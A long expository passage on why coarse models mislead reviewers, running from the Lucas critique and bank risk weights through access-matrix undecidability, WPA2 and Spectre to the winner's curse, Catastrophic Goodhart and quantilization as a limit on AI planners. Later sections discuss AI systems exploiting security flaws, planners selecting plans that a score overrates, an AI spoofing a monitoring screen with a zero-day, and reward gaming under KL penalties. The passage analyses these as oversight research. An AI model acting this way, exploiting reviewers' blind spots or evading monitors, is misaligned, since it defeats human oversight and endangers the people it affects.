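Economists faced a similar question in 2026, when war with Iran stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Miami Herald, Goldman Sachs expected world GDP to fall by about 0.5% because of shortages of goods other than oil, and by about the same again because of the price of oil. It calculated that GDP could fall by 27% if every input were irreplaceable, but called this unrealistic. The Dallas Fed forecast that losing close to 20% of the world's oil would lower growth by an annualised 2.9 percentage points in the second quarter. Growth over the whole year would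 be 0.2 points lower if the strait closed for one quarter and 1.3 points lower if it closed for three, as CFO Dive reports. The length of the closure, which depended on the war, mattered more than any economic factor.

### When people respond to the policy

The German forecast relied on people using less gas as its price rose. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), Hassan points out that such predictions assume governments don't interfere with the price signal, and that there are plenty of examples of governments doing so. Germany gave households a rebate based on their past consumption, so someone paying 25 cents per kilowatt-hour still saved 25 cents by using one kilowatt-hour less. Had Germany capped the price at 12 cents, that person would have saved only 12 cents, and measurements of how people respond to a shortage might have been a poor guide to how much households would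 cut their gas use.

Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time estimated relations between aggregates, such as inflation and unemployment, from past data and used them to compare policies. Lucas objected that these relations come from people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so the relation can disappear once the government relies on it.

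Suppose that unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected. When inflation is higher than expected, firms mistake the general rise in prices for higher demand and hire more workers, so each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. (The figures are invented.) For decades, inflation averages 2% and everyone expects 2%. In the years when it reaches 4%, unemployment is 5%. A government that sees this pattern decides to keep inflation at 4% for good. Unemployment falls to 5% at first, but people soon come to expect 4% inflation, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 4%.

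More data from the earlier decades would only have confirmed the pattern. As with the saved login, the record is accurate, but its average depends on something that the model omits and the plan changes, in this case people's expectations. Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. This is hard to do, since economists can disagree about what those things are. Aggregates can still be useful despite the critique. For example, a government that raises inflation for a single month, without warning, might get roughly the result that the old data predict.

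### Which ratio should a bank regulator watch?

Bank regulators know that the people they supervise will respond. A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. The simplest measure of safety is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. The Basel rules, an international agreement on bank capital, relied mainly on a more detailed measure before the 2008 crisis. It multiplies each asset by a weight for its riskiness, so that a government bond might count for nothing and a business loan for its full value:

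risk-weighted ratio = capital / sum of (risk weight × asset)

In their speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that the leverage ratio explained which banks failed in the crisis better than the more detailed risk-weighted ratio, which had almost no explanatory power. This was so even though the risk weights contain real information, since a bank full of government bonds is normally safer than one full of business loans. The title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee without knowing any physics.

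*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) compares simple and complex ways of predicting bank failure. A later version by Aikman and others reports that, among large banks in several countries, leverage and the ratio of loans to deposits often predicted failure better than more complex measures. Their simulations suggest this is partly because complex rules need more data to estimate, and do worse when data are scarce and extreme losses are more common than a bell curve would imply.

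The leverage ratio doesn't always predict better than the risk-weighted ratio. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio was better in some conditions. They also looked for signs that banks had manipulated the weights.

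A bank doesn't need to break any rule to make the weights misleading. The Cato Institute describes how banks loaded up on assets with low risk weights, so that much of the risk they took became invisible to the regulator. Suppose that a bank has €4.8 billion of capital and must keep its risk-weighted ratio at 8% or more. It starts with the assets in the first row, in billions of euros:

| | Business loans (weight 100%) | Securities (20%) | Government bonds (0%) | Total assets | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
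|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 8% | 4.8% |
| Adapting to risk weights | 30 | 150 | 40 | 220 | 8% | 2.2% |
| Adapting to leverage | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In the second row, the bank has sold half its loans and borrowed to buy highly rated securities. Its risk-weighted ratio is unchanged, but a 2.2% fall in the value of its assets would now wipe out its capital. If the securities are riskier than their weight implies, as many mortgage securities were in 2008, the ratio doesn't reflect the extra risk. If the regulator watches only leverage, the bank can swap every government bond for a riskier loan, as in the third row. Banks can also move assets off their balance sheets. The United States had a leverage rule before the crisis, but it did not count assets held that way.

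Regulators now set minimums for both ratios. The Basel rules added a minimum leverage ratio of 3% after the crisis, which would stop the bank in the second row from growing beyond €160 billion. The risk-weighted minimum rules out the third row. A bank that meets both minimums can still look for assets that are riskier than their weights.

The leverage ratio's good record of predicting bank failures comes mostly from a time when few regulators outside North America enforced it, so most banks had little reason to manage it. Lucas's critique applies here as much as to inflation, so the ratio may predict failures less well once every bank has to meet it.

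## Can security be judged from a list of who has access to what?

Operating systems record and enforce who may open which file, so a reviewer can look up permissions exactly, whereas a bank regulator has to estimate how risky an asset is. Someone reviewing a change to a hospital's network might therefore track permissions and ignore what the programs do with them. Computer scientists have studied this coarse model since the 1970s and have found questions that can't be answered with it and attacks that it doesn't represent.

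### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that the user has over the resource. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, give an example in which Sam creates two files, Code and Data, then lets Joe run the first and read the second:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
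| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The table changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and files. One command in the example lets the owner of a file enter "read" in anyone's cell for that file. The model leaves out what the files contain and what the programs compute, but Harrison and colleagues argued it could describe almost all the protection schemes anyone had proposed.

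A reviewer wants to know whether someone could ever gain a right they shouldn't have. Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that lacked it, and that a table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are harmless, such as when an owner chooses to share a file, so the reviewer removes the people trusted with the right, such as Sam, from the table and asks whether anyone else could leak it. In this example, only an owner may share a file and no command transfers ownership, so Joe can never give a third person the right to read Data.

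### No general test for leaks

The question can be much harder for other sets of commands. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a right can leak. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time, by following a finite list of rules. Mathematicians had already shown that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

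In the proof, each cell of the tape becomes a user. Each user owns the next one, which keeps them in order, and has a right over itself that records the symbol in the cell. One user also has a right that marks the machine's position and current state. If the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is at the second cell in state *q*, the table is:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
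| User 1 | W | own | | |
| User 2 | | X, *q* | own | |
| User 3 | | | Y | own |
| User 4 | | | | Z, end |

Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. Suppose that under one rule, a machine that reads X in state *q* writes Y, moves left and switches to state *p*. The matching command checks that a user has both X and *q*, replaces them with Y, and gives *p* to the user on the left. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. The right named after the final state can then leak only if the machine reaches that state, so a general test for leaks could also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, and no such test is possible.

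A reviewer can still find a leak by trying longer and longer sequences of commands. But if there is no leak, the search may go on forever without confirming that there is none.

Real computers have limited memory, so the question is decidable, but it can still be hard to answer. Ten users, 20 files and three rights give 600 entries, each present or absent, and so 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, possible tables. Harrison and colleagues show that even when no command can create anything, the general problem belongs to a class of problems that probably require exponential time.

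The reviewer of such a fixed system can get a conservative bound much faster by ignoring every deletion. Commands check only for rights that are present, so deleting a right never makes a new command possible. The reviewer can keep adding rights until no command can add another, which takes at most 600 additions. Any right still missing from a cell can never appear there. This method produces some false alarms, for instance when a command requires two rights that nobody ever holds at the same time.

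This shortcut works only if a leak means that a right reaches a cell that lacked it at the start. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, point out that the 1976 definition also counts a right that someone removes and then gives back. Harrison and colleagues overlooked this in a proof about a simpler class of systems, and Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof. They also showed that whether a right can leak remains undecidable in general when leaks are defined relative to the starting table.

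Harrison and colleagues did not want their result to discourage anyone trying to verify an operating system. The result rules out a single test for all systems, but a reviewer may still be able to settle the question for one system, as with Sam and Joe, or for a restricted class of systems.

### Four rules that make the question easy

A useful restriction appeared the same year. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, had noticed that people kept breaking into supposedly secure systems within hours. They blamed this partly on simple protection rules that could interact in extremely complex ways. Their solution, the take-grant model, fixes the rules in advance. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, lists four:

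- **Take:** a user with the "take" right over someone or something can copy any right that it has.
- **Grant:** a user with the "grant" right over someone or something can give it any right that the user has.
- **Create:** a user can create a new user or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a user can give up rights.

Even these rules can have surprising results. Suppose Sam can read the payroll file and can take rights from Joe, while Joe has no rights over Sam. It looks as though rights can pass only from Joe to Sam. But if they cooperate, Joe can get access to the payroll file in four steps:

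1. Joe creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Sam takes from Joe the right to grant rights to the folder.
3. Sam grants the folder the right to read the payroll file.
4. Joe takes that right from the folder.

The direction of a take or grant right doesn't matter between cooperating users, so the reviewer can treat everyone connected by such rights as one group. The others in a group can get any right that one member has. Links that pass through files need more care, but the whole test takes time proportional to the number of users, files and rights in the starting system, even though users can create as many new objects as they like. A similar test checks whether someone could obtain a right without any of its original holders giving it away.

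A small change in what the planner is allowed to do can therefore greatly change how hard the reviewer's question is. Bishop describes a result by Harrison and Ruzzo about systems in which nobody can delete anything. The reviewer can always determine whether a right can leak if each command checks for only one right, but the question is undecidable again if commands can check for two.

The take-grant model is easy to analyse partly because its rules are crude. If Sam has the grant right over Joe, Sam can give Joe any right that Sam has. A hospital could not use these rules to let a manager share the staff rota but not the payroll. It might prefer richer rules, even though they make security harder to analyse. A sensible compromise would let a vendor's plan change who has which rights, but require a separate review for any plan that adds a new kind of command.

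### Information can move when rights don't

If Sam reads the payroll file and emails Joe the figures, Joe learns what is in the file without having the right to read it, and the access matrix doesn't change. To cover such cases, Bishop adds a second set of rules for how information moves. For example, if one user can write to a mailbox and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second. Bishop treats any information that could move as if it had moved, which is the cautious choice for a reviewer who can't watch what people do.

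Bishop also distinguishes safety from security. A model is "safe" if nobody in it can obtain something forbidden. A real system is "secure" only if its model is safe and the system correctly implements that model. Researchers check safety far more often because it is so hard to show that an implementation is correct. In the earlier saved-login example, the matrix could correctly list a contractor as having no administrator access but omit the password an administrator had left on the contractor's machine.

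### When does a device install its key?

The same gap can remain after researchers have proved a system secure. WPA2 encrypts traffic on Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers published proof sketches that the core of this "four-way handshake" was secure. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens broke WPA2 without guessing the network's password (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*).

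The earlier proofs dealt with who could learn the key. They did not model when a device installs the key, which makes it ready for encrypting messages. WPA2 combines the key with a number that must be different for each message. The device counts upwards from a starting value, and goes back to that value whenever it installs a key. This is harmless if the device installs each key only once, but the protocol did not guarantee that. An attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which caused the numbers to repeat and allowed the attacker to decrypt messages. The attacker didn't need to learn the key, so the attack did not contradict the proofs.

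Fixing the problem took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested a countermeasure, and the standards body, IEEE, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers showed how to bypass both. One of their new attacks involved a power-saving sleep mode that appears unrelated to security.

Cremers and colleagues then built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to show these attacks. It includes the sleep mode, the handshakes and the encryption of messages. Such models traditionally assume that encryption is perfect, but this one lets an attacker exploit repeated numbers. The model reproduced the known attacks when the countermeasures were left out. The researchers then added some of the later countermeasures and used a proof program to show that the keys stay secret and the attacks no longer work.

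This refinement succeeded, but it came three years after the first attack, and the researchers knew from that attack which detail to add. The Wi-Fi standard is more than 3,000 pages long, so a reviewer in 2005 would have had little reason to single out key installation or sleep mode.

### What the processor does while it waits

Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits a gap in a model that nearly all software relies on, in which a processor carries out instructions in order. A fast processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early to avoid waiting for data from memory. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and restores its earlier visible state.

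This discarded work can affect security, although engineers had assumed it did not. It leaves traces, for example in the cache, which stores recently used data for quick access. These traces affect how long later operations take, and an attacker who measures the timing can infer secret data. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), this breaks the assumption that a processor will faithfully execute software, including its safety checks. When a program checks whether a request is allowed, the processor may start carrying out a forbidden request before the check is finished. The attacks can reveal data but not alter it. They affect processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, which are in billions of devices.

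A permissions table could be entirely correct on such a machine, and so could a proof about the software if it relied on the usual model of the processor.

Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, explain the problem in terms of merged states. The programmer's model combines many hidden states of the processor, such as different contents of the cache, into one visible state. A processor counts as correct if every program produces the right visible result:

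visible part of (hidden state after the program runs) = result in the programmer's model

This condition resembles Beckers and Halpern's test for a coarse causal model, in which two routes must lead to the same result. But it allows the processor to take any amount of time to reach that result, and the time depends on the hidden state. The contents of the cache are therefore relevant to whether a program leaks a secret, at least when an attacker can measure time, even though they are conditionally irrelevant to the answer the program calculates.

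Refining the model is hard here because manufacturers don't publish the details of their processors. McIlroy and colleagues, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, built a more detailed model and proved that one defence worked against one variant of the attack, but they found no effective software defence against another. Making timers less precise did not solve the problem either, because an attacker can amplify small differences in timing.

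One defence inserted a barrier at every branch in a program to stop the processor from guessing ahead. It made one set of JavaScript tests 2.8 times slower. Two others slowed the tests by 10% and 19% but covered fewer cases. An engineer working on an unrelated speed improvement accidentally removed some of the defences. Chrome eventually put code from different websites into separate processes so that an attack could reach fewer secrets.

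Kocher and colleagues argue that a lasting solution to leaks through the processor requires manufacturers to specify which information a chip may reveal. Programmers could then check their software against that specification without knowing every detail of the chip. For now, a reviewer who wants to rule out such leaks has to trust the manufacturer or keep sensitive data on separate hardware.

### Where verified software goes wrong

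WPA2 and Spectre are famous because security failed in both cases, so they are a poor guide to how often a proof can be trusted. Compilers are a fairer comparison. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program do the wrong thing. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point without warning.

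One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Early versions still contained errors, but in parts the proof did not cover. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which the tests found no wrong-code errors. Yang and colleagues had spent about six CPU-years (one processor running for six years) looking for them, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). Random tests can miss rare errors, but the same method had found plenty in the unverified compilers, so this result is good evidence that the proof prevented the kind of mistake it was meant to prevent.

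*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified parts, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about the surrounding software. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems.

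A reviewer with limited time should therefore examine the assumptions a proof depends on before rechecking the proof itself. For an access matrix, this means asking how users prove their identity, where their passwords are stored, and which programs act on their behalf.

An attacker will look in the same places, and AI systems have become much better at this. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both models had compromised a hardened simulated company network with no planted way in. The models' safeguards were switched off, a setup error gave them extra starting access, and they faced no active defenders.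 The fact that nobody has yet found a way around a system's permissions is therefore weaker evidence that the system is secure.

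## What changes when a planner searches through the details?

An attacker deliberately looks for gaps in a security model, but a planner can find similar gaps just by comparing many plans and proposing the one that scores best. Some plans score well because they are good, and others because the model is wrong about them. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model greatly overrates.

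### How much of the best score is error?

Suppose a hospital's planner uses a coarse model to forecast how much money each plan for installing new software would save. The plans' true savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, so about two-thirds of them fall within $10,000 of the average. The model's errors follow a bell curve of the same width, centered on zero, and are unrelated to a plan's true savings. The forecast for a randomly chosen plan is therefore right on average.

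The forecast for the highest-scoring plan is too high on average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply a formula that animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. If *s* is the standard deviation of the true values and *e* is that of the errors:

real share of the winner's advantage = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

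When the two are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average plan is error:

| Plans compared | Winner's forecast advantage | True advantage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $21,800 | $10,900 | $10,900 |
| 1,000 | $45,800 | $22,900 | $22,900 |
| 1,000,000 | $68,800 | $34,400 | $34,400 |

Searching still helps here, because the best of a million plans is better than the best of ten. The model remains useful for ranking, but its forecast for the chosen plan gets worse as the search grows. If the plans hardly differ in true value, the planner mostly picks the plan with the largest overestimate. Among a million plans, the largest overestimate averages about 4.9 standard deviations, or $49,000. A reviewer who checked the model on 100 ordinary plans would typically see no overestimate larger than about $25,000.

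Approving every plan with a positive forecast causes a similar problem. Suppose a group of plans would each lose $10,000, and the forecasts have the same random errors as before. About 16% of the plans would appear to save money, about $5,300 each on average, and the reviewer would approve only those.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 others. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 fresh questions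 removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### An accurate model can still promise false gains

Fresh data can correct for random errors, but a coarse model that omits an important detail will make the same mistake each time. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrate this with a simulated programme that assigns refugees to cities. They designed the simulation so that no assignment method could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. They applied a published method that learns from past placements, chooses the assignment with the best predicted result, and uses that prediction to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain was about 60%, although the true gain was zero.

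Bastani and colleagues show that false gains can arise even when a model is accurate on new cases, well calibrated and based on randomly assigned placements. Training one model to choose the assignment and another to evaluate it doesn't solve the problem, because the two can share a bias. For example, learning software often smooths over unusual cases to limit the influence of a few examples. This causes only small errors for typical placements, but an optimiser may choose mostly placements with large errors.

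Refugee matching may still work in practice. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the researchers behind one of the matching methods developed estimates of its gains that don't depend on such a model. Researchers can generally make such estimates by looking only at past cases where chance produced the same decision the new method would have made. This requires many past decisions with known probabilities, which a hospital board choosing a software plan doesn't have.

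### When a few errors are enormous

If the model's errors follow a bell curve, enormous errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one plan in 10,000 falls into a blind spot, where the standard deviation of the errors is $300,000 instead of $10,000. A planner that compares ten plans will almost never encounter one of these, and its choice will still save about $10,900 more than the average plan. Comparing 1,000 plans raises that saving to about $22,000. But a planner that compares a million will find about 100 plans in the blind spot and choose one of them. The model will forecast an advantage of about $750,000 over the average plan, while the true advantage will average less than $1,000, far below what the planner would have gained by comparing only ten.

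Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They study heavy-tailed errors, which means that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Write V for a plan's true value and X for the error in its score, and suppose that a planner picks at random from all plans with a score of at least *t*. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as *t* rises:

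average of V among plans with V + X ≥ *t* → average of V among all plans

In the limit, selection achieves nothing, because an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected plans keeps rising with *t* instead. Both results assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is often false in practice. They also examined two reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training, and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it is little evidence about a model of a hospital or an economy.

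*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof that if a score is never wrong by more than ε for any available plan, the highest-scoring plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many plans are searched. A small error on the plans that someone has tested doesn't establish this limit for the others. In the saved-login example, the average error was 2.3 percentage points, but the largest was about 58. The proof would therefore limit the loss only to about 116 points, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100.

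### A planner that only wants to finish sooner

Searching through plans can raise the risk of a breach even if causing one isn't the planner's goal. Suppose a saved administrator login lets the contractor work faster, because nobody has to approve each change, and the planner proposes the fastest plan that passes review. If 2% of plans use a machine with a saved login, the chance of finding at least one such plan is 18% among ten plans and 87% among 100. If the planner chooses such a plan whenever it finds one, the risk of a breach rises to about 12% when it compares ten plans and 52% when it compares 100. The reviewer's forecast is 2.18% in both cases.

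Software planners have made this kind of mistake with models they learned from experience. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such models, which predict what will happen if a robot or program takes a given action. A planner chooses actions with favourable predictions, so it tends to select those whose results the model overestimates. The problem is especially clear when a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. The planner then moves towards actions that the recordings barely cover, and the model has to extrapolate their results.

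Wang and colleagues cite three systems, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, whose designers analysed this difficulty. One remedy is to make the planner avoid predictions that the model rates as uncertain, though the COMBO researchers found cases in which these ratings were too unreliable to help. Another project, CAP, dealt with planners that choose actions because the model underestimates how unsafe they are, so that a plan meets its safety limit in the model but exceeds it when carried out.

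Calibration that holds only on average doesn't solve the problem. Of all the plans to which a model gives a 2% risk, 2% may go wrong, but the few that the planner selects may be much riskier. Wang and colleagues say that few of the studies they examined measured both the model's confidence about dangerous actions and the risk of the plans planners then chose. Much of the evidence comes from simulated tasks, so it shows that the mechanism is real but not how often it would injure anyone.

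### Air conditioning in the 10th century

Planners could also use facts that the reviewer has never heard of. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if others can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice in play on the board, but the novice still knows that it won't knock the board over.

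A companion article, *strong uncontainability*, describes a more extreme case. Someone from the 10th century could suggest sensible ways to cool a house, such as diverting a stream through the living room, but could not suggest an air conditioner. Even after carefully studying an exact blueprint, they would not expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

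By itself, this example shows a reviewer failing to recognise a good plan. A cautious 10th-century reviewer would reject the air conditioner and stay hot. The danger comes when a reviewer approves any plan they cannot see causing harm, because they will then approve a machine that seems to do nothing. A reviewer who insists on understanding how a plan works avoids that mistake but rejects the plans for which a more knowledgeable planner would be most useful.

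How often this will happen depends on how well people understand the domain. *Strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as a worrying example, because it is complicated and people have repeatedly found surprising ways to influence it. Chemists, however, know the rules of their field well enough to be confident that no planner, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. People in the 10th century did not know the laws behind air conditioning, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know every law that matters. This history is a reason to expect some surprises, but not equally in every field.

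### A fusion generator that could become a bomb

Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a danger that the reviewer could easily have understood but never asked about. Someone asks GPT-N, a hypothetical future language model, to design a fusion generator cheap enough to build in a garage. The design works, and its owner publishes the plans, which can't be taken back once they are public. Soon everyone has clean power, but everyone can also build a nuclear weapon, because the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. Asking GPT-N about this risk would have revealed it.

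The owner's forecasts of cost and power could all have been correct. The owner's mistake was leaving a harm off the list of outcomes, so a more accurate model of the generator's performance would not have helped. Adding "Could this become a weapon?" to the list would fix the problem for this design, but another invention might need a question that nobody has written down.

Some readers objected that the scenario has little to do with AI, since a human inventor could make the same mistake. Wentworth has largely accepted this. The scenario's point is that if a planner can design machines far beyond what people understand, something in the process must be equally good at noticing problems with them. Another reader objected that no technology is perfectly safe, which is too obvious to be worth saying. Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft with identical, adjacent levers for the flaps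 and landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear while landing, until someone put a small rubber wheel on one lever. A designer can fix such a problem once, but relying on users to be careful risks failure with every use.

The objector replied that accident rates had probably been falling for centuries, as people learned how accidents happen. If the chance of failure keeps shrinking, the total number of accidents could stay limited. That is plausible for mistakes that people survive and study, but less comforting for a design that makes nuclear weapons widely available, since the first mistake may be irreversible.

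A reviewer could ask the AI which questions to ask. This would probably have worked for GPT-N, which knew about the bomb and had no reason to hide it. But if the AI says the design is safe and the reviewer can't judge its reasons, the reviewer still has to trust the AI. One reader of Wentworth's scenario suggested an AI that would help only once it believed the user understood the consequences. That would catch a question the user forgot to ask, but the AI would have to know which consequences matter.

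### Would the model have to know every software flaw?

In the discussion of davidad's plan for a broad world model, one commenter tested the idea on the modest goal of making a screen that reliably shows which program a computer is running. An AI could defeat this just by using a zero-day, a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about, to change what the screen shows. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every possible zero-day, or whether engineers would have to verify all the software and hardware. Either requirement would make it hard to believe davidad's estimate that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

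Another participant replied that the model doesn't need a list of flaws. A checker could reject any action if the model can't confidently rule out that it exploits a flaw. Training could also penalise these actions, which would teach the AI to propose simpler ones that are easier to check. The commenter found this more promising because checking a single action is easier than proving that a whole system has no flaws. For instance, a reviewer can approve a command that adds two numbers without knowing whether the email program has a zero-day.

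This is a good answer to the claim that the model must know everything, but it's unclear which useful actions would pass. The commenter doubted that anyone would soon have even the screen guarantee for an AI doing useful work, and had no idea how to begin proving that a sentence won't manipulate its reader. The participant who defended conservative models agreed that nobody knew how much a reviewer could demand. Proofs have since become much easier to produce, but someone still has to write the model of the computer or the reader that the proof relies on.

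### Limiting the search

Since searching harder makes large errors more likely, a reviewer could require the planner to search less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a precise version called quantilization. The planner starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would propose. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, which is the top tenth when *q* = 0.1.

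Dropping the other nine-tenths makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before, so no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. If harm can't be negative, it follows that:

expected harm under quantilization ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of ordinary plans

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the same limit in its summary of Taylor's work, at most 10 times the ordinary harm for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01. The reviewer can apply this limit without knowing what the harm is or which plans cause it. In the saved-login example, ordinary plans carry an average risk of 2.18%, so at *q* = 0.1 the risk is at most 21.8%. Only someone who knew about saved logins could calculate the true worst case, which is 12.8%. It occurs if all the plans with saved logins are in the top tenth, where they would make up a fifth of the plans.

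The following table combines these risks with the savings from the hospital's bell curves, measured against the average plan:

| How the planner chooses | Average true advantage | Guaranteed limit on risk of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary plan | $0 | 2.18% |
| Random plan from the top 44% | $6,300 | 5% |
| Random plan from the top 10% | $12,400 | 21.8% |
| Random plan from the top 1% | $18,800 | none |
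| Best of a million | $34,400 | none |

A reviewer who accepts a risk of at most 5% would therefore give up more than four-fifths of the savings that a full search could find. At *q* = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 218%, which is uninformative because no risk can exceed 100%. If ordinary plans carried a risk of one in 100,000, the reviewer could use *q* = 0.01 and still guarantee a risk of at most one in 1,000. Quantilization is therefore much more useful where ordinary plans are already very safe.

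Quantilizing also suits the central problem of this kind of review, which is that a score may be accurate on average for ordinary plans but badly wrong for any particular one. Under that assumption, Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* concludes that a planner that wants the best guaranteed result, whatever the errors are, should quantilize, or do nothing if even quantilizing can't guarantee a benefit.

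A looser limit on how far the planner departs from ordinary behaviour might not be enough. AI developers often train models with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much a model's behaviour has changed on average. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score while keeping this measure close to zero. It only has to take an action with an enormous score slightly more often than before. Quantilization instead limits how much more likely each action can become.

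Carey's *When to use quantilization* explains that quantilization works best when omitted details can only make a plan worse. If they can also make it much better, people's ordinary plans may do well because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. Picking from the top tenth could then keep the harms and lose the benefits. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only copying ordinary behaviour gives a guarantee. Carey thought experiments would have to show whether quantilization suits any important tasks.

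Long plans create another difficulty because quantilizing six steps separately at *q* = 0.1 can make a particular combination of steps a million times as likely. This matters if steps are dangerous only together, such as an administrator's login in one step and an open network connection in another. It doesn't matter if the harms of the steps simply add up. Quantilizing the whole plan restores the tenfold limit, but the reviewer then needs a distribution of ordinary whole plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also warns that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance, so users will be tempted to keep lowering it until something fails, possibly without warning.

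### Changing the details to see what happens

A plan that scores well only because of a lucky detail should do worse when that detail changes. A reviewer could therefore vary everything the coarse model omits, such as the machine, the date or the staff on duty, and reject plans whose results depend on those details. One commenter on davidad's plan suggested testing an AI in many different simulated worlds, to show that its good behaviour doesn't depend on one world model being exactly right. The commenter thought this might give 80% confidence of success, while davidad seemed to want more than 95%.

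Wang and colleagues describe ways to test whether such changes matter for a decision. A researcher can alter the model's estimate of the present state, lengthen its forecast, or check whether the planner is choosing actions for which several models give different predictions. A change counts as important if it affects something relevant to safety, such as which plan is safest or whether a plan stays within its limits. This standard excludes many harmless errors, such as getting the colour of a wall wrong.

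For this test, the reviewer needs something more detailed than the coarse model: real machines, a realistic simulation or a detailed model that someone else runs. A model that doesn't represent saved logins gives the same 2.18% for every machine, so changing the machine in the model reveals nothing. Comparing several coarse models won't help if they all omit the same detail, because their predictions will match and all be wrong.

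Rare details also take many trials to find. If 2% of machines have a saved login, a reviewer has to try 149 random machines for a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Finding a problem is easier if the planner has already selected a dangerous machine. In a good simulation, that machine would be breached in 60% of runs and nearly every replacement in only 1%, so a few dozen runs on the original and its replacements would reveal the difference.

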